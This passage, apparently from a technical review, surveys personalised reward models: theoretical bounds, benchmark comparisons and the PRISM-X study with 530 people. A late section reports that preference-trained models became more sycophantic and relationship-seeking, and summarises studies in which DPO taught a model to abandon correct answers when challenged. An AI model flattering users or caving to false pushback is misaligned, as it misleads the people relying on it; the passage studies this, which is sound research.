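$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}$$

The left part comes from errors in the distance measure and prototypes, and it falls only with more training users. The right part comes from estimating the new user's weights from $n$ comparisons.

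The proof assumes a linear distance measure and answers spread evenly over a sphere, but real answers are not spread this way. It also covers only the ideal-point version of PAL, and the Reddit results came from a different version. The bound compares PAL with the best possible set of $K$ prototypes, so it leaves out the error for users whose preferences don't fit any blend of prototypes.

### More users or more comparisons from each

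In PAL's bound for new users, extra comparisons from the same training users do nothing for the left part. Barreto and colleagues obtain a similar result without assuming prototypes or a particular kind of model. They take a model $c$ that receives the user as an input, draw $m$ users at random, and collect $n$ comparisons from each. Let $L_S(c)$ be the model's average loss on this sample, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}(c)$ its expected loss on a random comparison by a random user. Their Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

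$$\big|L_{\mathcal{D}}(c) - L_S(c)\big| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{V}(\ell_c \mid H)\big] + \mathbb{V}\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_c \mid H]\big)\right)}\,\right]$$

where:

- $g = \ln(2/\delta)$, which grows slowly as one asks for more certainty.
- $\ell_c$ is the loss on one comparison. It is the usual logarithmic loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
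- $H$ is a randomly drawn user.
- $\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{V}(\ell_c \mid H)]$ is the within-user variance, meaning how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, averaged over people.
- $\mathbb{V}(\mathbb{E}[\ell_c \mid H])$ is the between-user variance, meaning how much people's average losses differ.

Only the within-user variance is divided by $n$, so with a fixed number of users, the bound approaches a positive constant as the number of comparisons per user grows. If a sample of 100 users is unrepresentative, collecting more comparisons from them won't correct that.

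Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05, the within-user variance is 0.05 and the between-user variance is 0.02. With 100 users, the bound is 0.085 with one comparison per user and 0.055 with 20. Even infinitely many comparisons per user would only lower it to 0.053. The next table divides a fixed total of 2,000 comparisons in different ways.

| Users | Comparisons each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.055 |
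| 200 | 10 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.019 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.017 |

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different user. The contribution of within-user variance depends only on that total, but between-user variance contributes less as the number of users $m$ grows.

The between-user variance depends on both the model and the users. In the necklace example, a pooled model that predicts a 66% chance that each user chooses the long answer has an average logarithmic loss of 0.48 for users like Ines and 1.01 for users like Tom. A model that predicts each user's true rate has a loss of 0.33 for both, so its between-user variance is zero. Barreto and colleagues point out that a user-aware model can reduce this source of error, although its greater complexity raises the bound.

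Proposition 1 applies to a model chosen before anyone looks at the data. It describes how accurately a sample can be used to estimate that model's quality, as a margin of error does for a poll. For a model trained on the sample, Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound, which replaces $g$ with $\ln(2|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|/\delta)$. Here $|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|$ is the number of models needed to approximate, to within a loss of $\alpha$, every model that training could produce.

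The second bound is too loose for planning a dataset. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, and ten settings of each are enough for the approximation, so that $|\mathcal{C}_\alpha|$ is $10^{1000}$. With 2,000 users making one comparison each and the same variances, the bound on the extra loss is about 1.9, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The formula still implies that adding users helps more than adding comparisons from each user, but a developer can't use it to work out how many are enough.

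### When one comparison per user is too few

Most of the personalised models described so far need more than one comparison per user for training. FSPO needs some of a person's comparisons as examples and at least one more to predict. With only one comparison per user, a reward-feature model would have to fit eight or more weights to a single choice.

With any design, a dataset in which each user ID appears only once is no more useful for learning individual tastes than an anonymous one, because the IDs don't show which choices came from the same person. If half of the comparisons favour short answers, for example, half the users may always want short answers, or every user may choose at random. Two comparisons per person would start to separate these cases, because people with stable tastes would choose the same way twice. Attributes and written profiles can still help when each person appears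 only once, because many people share them.

Proposition 1 can lead to a recommendation of one comparison per user because it assumes a model that can already adapt to each user. Barreto and colleagues connect it to their method by treating the fitting of a user's weights as part of the model. Each user then supplies some comparisons for fitting the weights and others for the model to predict, and $n$ counts only the latter.

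That changes the best way to divide 2,000 comparisons among users. Suppose fitting takes ten comparisons per user and the two variances stay the same. Recruiting as many people as possible means 181 users with 11 comparisons each, which gives a bound of 0.061. With 100 users and 20 comparisons each, the bound is 0.057. It is lowest, at 0.051, with about 142 users and 14 comparisons each, ten for fitting and four to be predicted. It is still better to recruit more people, but only after each person has made enough comparisons to show something about their taste.

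### Which users the data needs

More users also help only if their choices reveal what the model has to learn. For example, a model can't learn about warmth from a thousand people who choose purely by length. In May 2026, Kang stated this as a formal condition for models with shared features and personal weights.

Consider two models that assign the users almost the same weights but score the features differently, by enough to change somebody's best answer. The users' comparisons have to be able to tell the two models apart. Let $g(x,y)$ be the difference between the models' feature scores for an answer, and let $w_u$ be user $u$'s true weights. The condition requires that

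$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(x,y)^{\top} G\, g(x,y)\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^{\top}\big]$$

stays above some positive number for all such pairs of models, however close their weights are. This quantity is the average squared change in users' rewards when the feature scores change by $g$. In other words, the users' weights must span the reward directions that can change the best answer. A simple way to guarantee this is for the weights to span every direction.

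Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and two equally common kinds of user. The table shows $g^{\top}Gg$ when a model gets one feature wrong by one unit.

| Users' weights on (brevity, warmth) | Error in brevity | Error in warmth |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 1 | 0.01 |

The users in the top row have exactly opposite tastes, but their comparisons contain no information about warmth, so disagreement alone is not enough for the model to learn it. Comparisons from users in the bottom row do reveal errors in warmth, but so weakly that the model would need far more comparisons to learn it.

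Kang's main theorem is about a model that keeps learning while people use it. In each round, a random user sends a prompt, the model samples answers that favour its current reward estimates, the user picks one, and the model refits its features and weights to all the data so far. Regret is the reward a user loses by getting the answer the model ranks highest instead of the best one. If the diversity condition holds, the total expected regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If the condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learner whose sampling stays within a fixed factor of the reference model's.

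Both results need strong assumptions. The set of models the learner considers must include the true features and weights, and it must be closed and bounded, with rewards that vary continuously. For each user and prompt, one answer must be best by at least a fixed margin. The learner must also find the exact best fit to the data, and the users must form a fixed, finite group.

Under these assumptions, the diversity condition doesn't seem able to fail. In the top row of the table, for example, an error in warmth can't be detected, but it does no harm because neither kind of user gives warmth any weight. Kang proves in the appendix that any model that picks the wrong answer as best often enough to cause a given amount of regret must also predict choices worse than the true model by at least a fixed amount. Kang also proves that this gap in prediction is equivalent to the diversity condition.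 Together, these results imply that the condition always holds under the theorem's assumptions, so the lower bound never applies.

A second theorem covers training on a fixed dataset of comparisons between answers sampled from the reference model. The chance that a trained model causes any regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the number needed grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Kang's abstract links this rate to user diversity, but the proof does not use the diversity assumption. The rate is much faster than the one for shared adapters because the theorem requires a margin between the best answer and the rest.

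A logarithmic rate can still require a huge dataset. Suppose rewards lie between −3 and 3, and the closest model that makes mistakes has a loss only 0.01 above the true model's. The theorem guarantees that regret falls tenfold for about every 130 million extra comparisons. This is a worst-case figure, and learning was much faster in Kang's simulations. With ten users and ten features, the last mistakes in three runs came after roughly 103,000, 225,000 and 380,000 comparisons. Those simulated users were diverse by design, and Kang didn't test a case without diversity.

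Diversity matters most for new users like Ruth, whose tastes the shared features may miss, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Liu and colleagues' analysis is more informative here because it bounds how accurately training recovers the shared directions, which a new user would depend on. The bound gets worse as the weakest of the $k$ directions becomes rarer among the training users. Liu and colleagues interpret this result as a benefit of having similar users. Users do need to be similar enough for a few directions to describe them all, but if they all had identical weights on a set of features, the bound would be infinite for any $k$ above one.

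## Benchmark comparisons of shared and separate models

In theory, separate models need more comparisons from each user than shared models do, but can outperform them once they have enough. Two benchmark studies from 2025 seem to conflict on how well separate models work in practice. Separate reward models ranked second of eight options in one study, but did so badly in the other that the researchers call them impractical.

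### Many comparisons from a few users

Dong and colleagues compared reward models on three datasets. PersonalLLM has eight simulated users, each of which is an existing reward model. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. The third contains real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the team used only the choices of the five people who had judged the most pairs.

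One of the eight options, group preference optimisation (GPO), trains a small transformer on many users to predict a person's next comparison from numerical representations of their past ones. Another applies P-DPO's loss, including its generic user, to a reward model with learned user vectors. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices each option predicted correctly with the smallest and largest training sets.

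| Reward model | PersonalLLM, 1,000 | PersonalLLM, 100,000 | Reddit, 1,000 | Reddit, 35,000 | P-SOUPS, 1,000 | P-SOUPS, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, no further training | 62 | 62 | 65 | 65 | 51 | 51 |
| Three past comparisons in the prompt | 50 | 51 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Pooled | 68 | 74 | 59 | 64 | 50 | 49 |
| User ID in the prompt | 71 | 72 | 59 | 61 | 51 | 50 |
| VPL | 68 | 74 | 60 | 64 | 57 | 62 |
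| GPO | 72 | 81 | 50 | 59 | 49 | 51 |
| Separate models | 74 | 86 | 56 | 62 | 74 | 80 |
| Learned user vectors | 74 | 88 | 57 | 68 | 55 | 86 |

With the largest training sets, learned user vectors beat separate models by 2 points on PersonalLLM and by 6 points on each of the other two datasets. Separate models were clearly second-best on the two synthetic datasets. On the Reddit data, the only one of the three datasets with real people, separate models did slightly worse than the pooled model, and worse than an existing reward model that had not been trained on this data.

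The pooled model could do no better than chance on P-SOUPS because the users' tastes cancel out. Even a majority vote matches each user only 51% to 59% of the time. Putting the user's ID in the prompt didn't help, even with 50,000 comparisons. The cause was probably conflicting gradients in training, since the model had already seen every test user and identifiers worked well for familiar raters in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments. With 1,000 comparisons, learned vectors scored 55% and separate models 74%, but with 10,000 the learned vectors were ahead by 83% to 79%.

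It isn't clear whether these training sizes are per user or in total. Dong and colleagues refer to 100,000 comparisons per user for PersonalLLM. The 35,000 for Reddit is more likely a total, since Liu and colleagues had 5,373 comparisons from each of five people in the same data. Even if all the sizes are totals, the smallest training sets contain at least 125 comparisons per user.

### Room for personalisation

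Personalisation can't help much if a pooled model already predicts people's choices well, or if people choose so inconsistently that no model could. Dong and colleagues call the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the users' own consistency the "room for personalisation". In the necklace example, the pooled model reaches 66% and the users 90%, which leaves 24 percentage points of room.

For the Reddit data, a majority vote matches each of the five people's choices 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues think people are unlikely to repeat their own choices more than about 90% of the time, which would leave only 3 to 9 percentage points for improvement over the vote. The room for improvement may be larger, because the vote includes the person's own choice.

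The trained pooled model scored only 64%, but most of the 26-point gap between that score and 90% is probably due to its failure to predict judgements that the five people share. A better model of what makes a good summary would close that part without any information about the user. Measuring the room for personalisation from the trained pooled model instead would therefore probably make it look much bigger than it is.

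The best personalised model improved most on the pooled one where users disagreed most. The gain was 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on Reddit.

### The minority user

Averages across users can hide how accurate a model is for an unusual user. One of PersonalLLM's eight users disagrees with the majority on about two-thirds of pairs. The next table shows accuracy for each user on this dataset, with the unusual user in the last column.

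| Reward model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 83 | 82 | 82 | 78 | 86 | 73 | 58 | 35 |
| Separate models | 87 | 80 | 77 | 80 | 89 | 89 | 73 | 71 |
| Learned user vectors | 90 | 83 | 85 | 88 | 86 | 95 | 88 | 57 |

Learned vectors were better than separate models for six of the eight users but 14 points worse for user 8. The shared model matched user 8's choices 57% of the time, while reversing the majority vote would match them about 67% of the time, so the model had not fully learned that this user tends to disagree with the others. Part of the reason may be the generic term in its loss, which trains the same weights on the majority's choices.

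Dong and colleagues conclude that separate models protect minority preferences and learned vectors do so only partly. That is right for these two methods, but it doesn't hold for every shared model. GPO scored 81% for user 8, higher than the separate model, although it scored below 50% for users 2 and 7. VPL's accuracies were identical to the pooled model's for all eight users, as they would be if its reward model ignored the user. These results all concern a single unusual user, who is a reward model rather than a person.

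### New users with 30 to 300 comparisons

For new users, Dong and colleagues tested three ways of using a small number of comparisons, again on PersonalLLM. GPO predicted 83% of choices with 30 comparisons per user and 85% with 100 or 300. Separate models trained on each new user's full data also scored 85%, and the pooled model scored 74%.

The other two methods did not really improve on the pooled model. Using the separate model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%, and training the pooled model further on the new user's comparisons gave 71% to 73%.

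GPO's impressive result may depend on the dataset. PersonalLLM's eight reward models can be blended to create additional users. If the new users were made this way, their tastes lie within the range of the training users' tastes. On P-SOUPS, GPO did no better than chance even for users it was trained on.

### Losses on safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on personal preferences can make it worse at recognising safe answers and correct reasoning. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model that was good at both, then tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer. They report that separately fine-tuned reward models lost up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalisation tax".

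Their full results suggest a different explanation. The table gives the percentages after fine-tuning on P-SOUPS, where the losses were largest.

| Reward model | Users' choices | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51 | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Pooled | 49 | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| User ID in the prompt | 50 | 70 | 54 | 74 |
| Separate models | 66 | 82 | 77 | 76 |

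Separate models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, while the pooled model lost 22 and 26, with no gains to offset those losses. Separate models also lost less than the pooled model on PersonalLLM, and they lost nothing on Reddit. The damage therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on this kind of data, especially when the labels contradict each other, rather than from personalisation itself. The test didn't include the model with learned user vectors. RewardBench measures how a reward model ranks existing answers, so the losses don't show how much less safe a policy trained with that reward model would be.

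### PReF: few comparisons from many users

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method that gives each user a few weights on shared reward features. Because the weights and features multiply each other, training them together from random values can produce very different results from one run to the next. PReF therefore starts with a table of which answer each user chose, with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. Singular value decomposition approximates this table with a few numbers per user and a few per pair. Training then starts from these numbers to refine the weights and features.

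To fit a new user's weights with as few questions as possible, PReF asks about the pair whose outcome it is most uncertain about. With $\Delta\phi$ again the difference between two answers' features, it looks for the pair that maximises

$$\Delta\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta\phi, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i \sigma'(\hat w^{\top}\Delta\phi_i)\,\Delta\phi_i\,\Delta\phi_i^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, $\hat w$ is the current estimate of the weights, and $\lambda$ is the penalty on large weights. The slope of the logistic function, $\sigma'$, is 0.25 when the model assigns both choices equal probability and smaller otherwise. $H$ measures how much information the answers so far provide about each feature.

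Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and $\lambda$ is 1. Ruth has judged four pairs that differ by one unit of brevity and not at all in warmth, and picked the shorter answer in two of them. Her estimated weight on brevity is then zero, so each pair adds 0.25 to the entry for brevity in $H$, which rises from 1 to 2. The entry for warmth is still 1. Another pair that differs by one unit of brevity would score 1/2, and one that differs by one unit of warmth would score 1, so PReF selects the warmth pair next. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

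Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on two datasets with simulated users. The first has 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise or humorous answers. The second uses the profiles of 1,500 people from PRISM, with a language model choosing between answers on their behalf. The choices were simulated because PReF needs several users to judge the same pairs of answers, and PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts.

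With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's score for predicting choices was 10% to 15% higher than the pooled model's. Five answers were enough to put it ahead. A separate reward model did poorly with this little data, even though the team froze the language model and trained only the last layer to improve its chances. In an appendix that tests much larger numbers of answers, a model trained on one user's answers alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF.

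On the first dataset, PReF also compared well with other shared methods. With 20 answers from each user, the simulated users preferred PReF's outputs to the initial model's 85% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL and 61% for PAL. With five answers from each user, PReF and VPL were about equal.

The team also tried PReF on 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering. Each answered 15 questions and then chose between GPT-4o's usual answer and a personalised revision of it on 15 more. They preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But the team didn't compare these revisions with ones chosen to suit the average volunteer, so they may have been revisions that people in general would prefer.

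### Why the two studies disagree

The number of comparisons per user explains much of the conflict. In PReF's curves, separate models fail with 5 to 40 comparisons and catch up after 500 or more. Dong and colleagues trained their separate models on 1,000 or more comparisons per user, or 125 at the fewest. Their test on new users also fits this explanation, since GPO did better with 30 comparisons than separate models did with 1,000 for the dataset's original users. So does PPD's image experiment, where three separate models with unlimited labels beat the shared one.

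But this doesn't explain why learned vectors gained on separate models as the data grew. On P-SOUPS, they went from 19 points behind to 6 points ahead, although one would expect sharing to help most when each user has little data.

The number of users probably matters here. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, with 1,000 fixed features and eight shared directions, a model shared by eight users has 1,008 parameters to estimate per user, slightly more than the 1,000 for a separate model. With 67 users, 80% of those in PReF's smaller dataset, the shared model has about 127 per user.

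PReF's decomposition separates users with different tastes before the main training begins, whereas a shared model with learned vectors has to learn during training to use the vectors. After that, it can learn to recognise expertise or style from all six users' choices, including those of users who dislike these qualities. This would explain its slow start and later lead.

Separate training can lose even when users have long histories. LINEUP, which shares nearly all its weights across users, beat private adapters for such users, although it learned from their past texts instead of comparisons.

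### When the comparisons come from real people

Both studies rely mainly on simulated users, who tend to disagree more clearly and choose more consistently than people do. For PReF's version of PRISM, for example, Shenfeld and colleagues selected controversial prompts, rewrote answers to suit particular users, and told the language model to judge which answer suited the user rather than which was better in general. All three steps increase the potential benefit of personalisation.

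*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested PReF and several other methods on PRISM participants' actual choices. It also used Reddit summaries, probably with the simulated users who always want either longer or shorter summaries, since it describes the preferences there as binary and stylistic. One baseline gives each user a separate small network on top of a shared language model. The table shows accuracy on new users, who had about 100 comparisons each in the Reddit data and 15 in PRISM, including those held back for testing.

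| Reward model | Reddit (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 73.7 | 64.5 |
| Separate small networks | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 87.0 | 62.5 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 60.3 |
| LoRe | 82.6 | 56.5 |

No personalised method beat the pooled model on PRISM, and the separate networks did no better than guessing there. The separate networks did beat the pooled model on Reddit, where there was more data per user and only one simple preference to learn. Kang calls the evidence for personalisation mixed, and cites this study for the finding that pooled models often match or beat personalised ones.

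PRISM's participants may still have personal tastes that these results don't reflect. The PRISM reward models had only half a billion parameters, and PReF had a weaker starting point than usual because different participants rarely judged the same pairs. Rezk and colleagues also had to modify PReF so that it could score single answers. Still, a developer would face these conditions with ordinary chat data.

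The team then tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to better outputs. They used each reward model to guide a language model by adding the reward to the log-probability of each possible next token, and checked whether this combined score ranked a user's preferred answer above the rejected one. Across methods, the rank correlation between the reward model's accuracy and the combined score's accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM.

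To test the outputs directly, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model writes a title for a researcher's abstract and the researcher's own title is the correct answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the word-overlap score was 45.5 without personalisation and 46.0 with guidance from either the pooled model or LoRe, although LoRe's reward model was 19 points less accurate than the pooled one at ranking titles. The similar scores suggest that the rewards hardly affected which words the model chose. Putting relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt raised the score to 48.9.

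They recommend this kind of prompting over personalised reward models for language models with at least 3 billion parameters. However, Pref-LaMP is a weak test of personal taste because the rejected title in each pair comes from a different paper on a similar topic. A model can often find the right title by checking which one fits the abstract. The pooled model chose the right title 85% of the time.

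The study also shows how misleading it can be to evaluate outputs with a reward model that helped produce them. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although guidance had raised the word-overlap score by only half a point.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation*, a later comparison, raises similar doubts about whether a few labelled pairs per user are worth collecting. It tested PReF, LoRe, PAL, VPL and GPO with labelled pairs made from up to eight of each user's past interactions. A ranking model that used only a user profile, with no labelled pairs, matched VPL, the best of these methods, on all three datasets. However, the labels were based on word overlap with the user's own text, not on anyone's choices.

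### Personalized RewardBench

The benchmark *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) is designed to separate personal preference from general quality. It starts with 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of points the person wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and another that avoids them. A reward model has to rank the first answer higher.

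Human annotators rated the first answers far higher on the personal points, at about 4.9 out of 5 against 1.5. The second answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, which may partly explain why models without any information about the user did much better than chance. The best of these models, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. When given the list of personal points, it was right 98% to 99% of the time, but it had used the same list to write the answers.

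Ma and colleagues also trained personalised reward models on other chat data. With Llama 3.1 8B, adding a profile of the user improved 12 of 15 results, usually by only a few points. The highest scores came from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, which reached 69% to 71% without a profile. One description of the setup suggests that even this model received some information about the user, so it may not be a purely pooled baseline.

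The benchmark can't settle whether shared or separate models are better, because it has only one question per person, which is too little data to train a separate model. VPL and PAL normally learn from several of a user's comparisons, so they also had to be altered. PAL's weights, for example, came from a network that took the user's recent posts as input.

Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark predicts which reward models will lead to good outputs better than earlier benchmarks do. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the resulting outputs. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the policy. Both figures are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance.

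## A test of personalised and pooled training with 530 people

Studies with real people have mostly compared a personalised model with one that had no preference training on the same data, as the FSPO study did. In May 2026, Kirk and colleagues published PRISM-X, in which people compared a personalised model with a pooled one. The participants had supplied some of the training data two years earlier.

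### The ratings and the four models

The training data is PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They asked each participant to hold six conversations, two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants saw answers to their opening prompt from up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two answers per turn. This produced 68,371 ratings, about 45 per person. Two answers to the same prompt make a comparison if their scores differ.

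No single model suited everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others.

For PRISM-X, 530 participants from 52 countries returned in September 2025. They talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- **Base:** Llama 3.1 8B with no further training.
- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO on the PRISM data.
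- **P-DPO:** the same model and data, with learned vectors for each participant.
- **Prompted:** Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a description of the participant in its prompt. The description gave either demographics alone or demographics, the participant's own statement of how an AI should behave, and a summary of their past choices written by GPT-4o.

All four models had instructions to answer in about 50 words. Each participant went through the same steps for four kinds of conversation, including one about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. They wrote a prompt, saw one answer from each model and picked a favourite. They then had two minutes to talk to all four models. Afterwards, they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated what they would pay for a weekly subscription.

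### A small gap between personalised and pooled training

The last three columns of the table compare each model with the base model.

| Model | First choice (%) | Odds of being ranked best | Rating (points) | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPO | 31.8 | 1.7 times | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5 | 1.6 times | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0 | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7 | 0.8 times | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

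Preference training clearly helped, but personalising it added little. P-DPO's ratings were 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's, which was statistically significant. Its lead in first choices was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054), and its lead in the final rankings was not significant (p = 0.31). A statistical model fitted to the full rankings estimates that people would place P-DPO above the pooled model 51% of the time (confidence interval 49% to 53%). Pooled training achieved about two-thirds of P-DPO's gain in first choices and three-quarters of its gain in ratings.

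Even P-DPO's 1.46-point lead may be an overestimate. Technical errors affected about 7% of conversations and were most common with the pooled model, and a model that failed on its first turn lost about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these errors statistically. When Kirk and colleagues instead dropped every trial that contained an error, P-DPO's lead shrank to 0.68 points, and when they dropped every participant who had encountered one, it shrank to 0.41. Both leads are small enough to be due to chance. The lead in first choices hardly changed, so it is better evidence that the personal vectors had an effect.

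Kirk and colleagues saw no sign that training one model on people who want contradictory things made it suit nobody very well. They suggest that most people share enough preferences to benefit from each other's ratings. They also suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised, if participants returned to the topics they had raised in 2023. Outdated preferences don't seem to explain the small gap, since 92% of participants agreed that the statement they wrote in 2023 still described what they wanted.

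The design could also have hidden some of the benefit of personalisation. Every answer was limited to about 50 words, so Ines and Tom could hardly have shown their different tastes in length. Around 45 ratings per person may be too few to learn a less common taste. An average can also hide large gains for a minority. If one participant in ten gained 15 points and the others gained nothing, the average gain would be 1.5 points.

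The small gap may not come from personal information, because P-DPO also differs from pooled DPO in its loss and its extra trainable vectors. Giving some participants another person's vectors would have separated these explanations, but the experiment did not do this.

Both the personalised and the pooled model had trained on every participant's ratings, so the results don't show how either would do with someone new like Ruth. The experiment also didn't include a separate model for each person. With so few ratings, such models would probably have done badly, as Rezk and colleagues' separate networks did on PRISM, but that wouldn't show how they would do with hundreds of comparisons per person. It is also unclear whether the gap would be the same for models with many more than 8 billion parameters.

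### Longer answers

The fine-tuned models succeeded partly because they wrote more. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds of being the first choice, so the 49-character difference from the base model corresponds to about 25% higher odds.

The next table shows each model's results relative to the base model, before and after adjusting for length.

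| Measure | P-DPO | Pooled | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being first choice | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.31 → 1.02 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Odds of being ranked best | 1.70 → 1.19 | 1.60 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Rating (points) | +5.78 → +3.26 | +4.33 → +2.54 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

Length accounts for nearly all of the pooled model's advantage in first choices, but not all of P-DPO's. Kirk and colleagues take this as evidence that the personal vectors capture something besides a liking for longer text. That is plausible for first choices, because the two fine-tuned models' first answers were equally long. But in the final rankings, the two models have the same odds after adjusting for length. This adjustment may also overcorrect in the final rankings, because people talk more to a model they like, so it produces more text.

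The training data already contained the preference for length. In the original study, Kirk and colleagues limited answers to 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings, but participants still rated longer answers higher.

Length also explains most of the prompted model's poor results. These results are weak evidence against prompting in general, since Kirk and colleagues used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with leading models, although participants rated the prompted 70-billion-parameter model 6 points lower than the 8-billion one.

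### Sycophancy and relationship-seeking

Fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.4 scored every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Compared with the base and prompted models, the two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy (excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and avoiding disagreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool, for instance by claiming shared experiences) and 0.46 higher on specificity (giving concrete, tailored answers).

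With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, each point of sycophancy with 2.3 and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.1. Multiplying these by how much each trait changed in the fine-tuned models gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. The split is rough because these are correlations, but it suggests that participants liked the fine-tuned models more for their specificity than for their sycophancy.

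The increase in sycophancy doesn't require any information about individual users. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training causes it. Suppose a user's prompt contains a false belief, and the reference model endorses that belief with probability $p$. Let $\bar r_{\mathrm{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\mathrm{correct}}$ be the average rewards of its answers that endorse the belief and of those that don't. If training is gentle enough that the policy stays close to the reference model, the probability of endorsement changes by about

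$$\frac{1}{\beta}\; p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\mathrm{agree}} - \bar r_{\mathrm{correct}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the same penalty strength as in DPO. If $p$ is 0.3, $\beta$ is 0.5 and agreement earns 0.1 more reward on average, endorsement rises by about 4 percentage points. If the reference model almost never endorses false beliefs, $p$ is close to zero and there is little to amplify. If the reward favours correction, the same formula predicts a fall.

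Ordinary DPO can produce a much larger effect. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose training stages are public. After the model answered factual questions correctly, they told it that it was wrong and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during the DPO stage. Six related training methods had the same effect, while training the model to imitate the preferred answers caused less than half the increase.

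The training pairs contained no examples of a model giving in like this. In about half of them, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small one the rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. OLMo 3 seems to have learned this difference during DPO, along with the difference in quality. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. It also fell slightly during the DPO stage of another open model, Tülu 3. Whether DPO makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on the data.

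The pooled model in PRISM-X shows that preference training can make answers longer and more sycophantic without personalisation. A user-conditioned model could still learn to agree more with people who reward agreement and less with people who don't, whereas a pooled model has to apply the average preference to everyone. P-DPO had the highest average sycophancy score of the four models, at 3.09, but Kirk and colleagues don't report whether it differed significantly from the pooled model's.

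Personal information can also affect a model's sycophancy when the model hasn't been trained on it. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine leading models context about their users, such as personality traits and past conversations. This context made the models more emotionally aligned with their users, but its effect on the models' independence of judgement depended on the role they played.

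### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on their demographics, description of their values and statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

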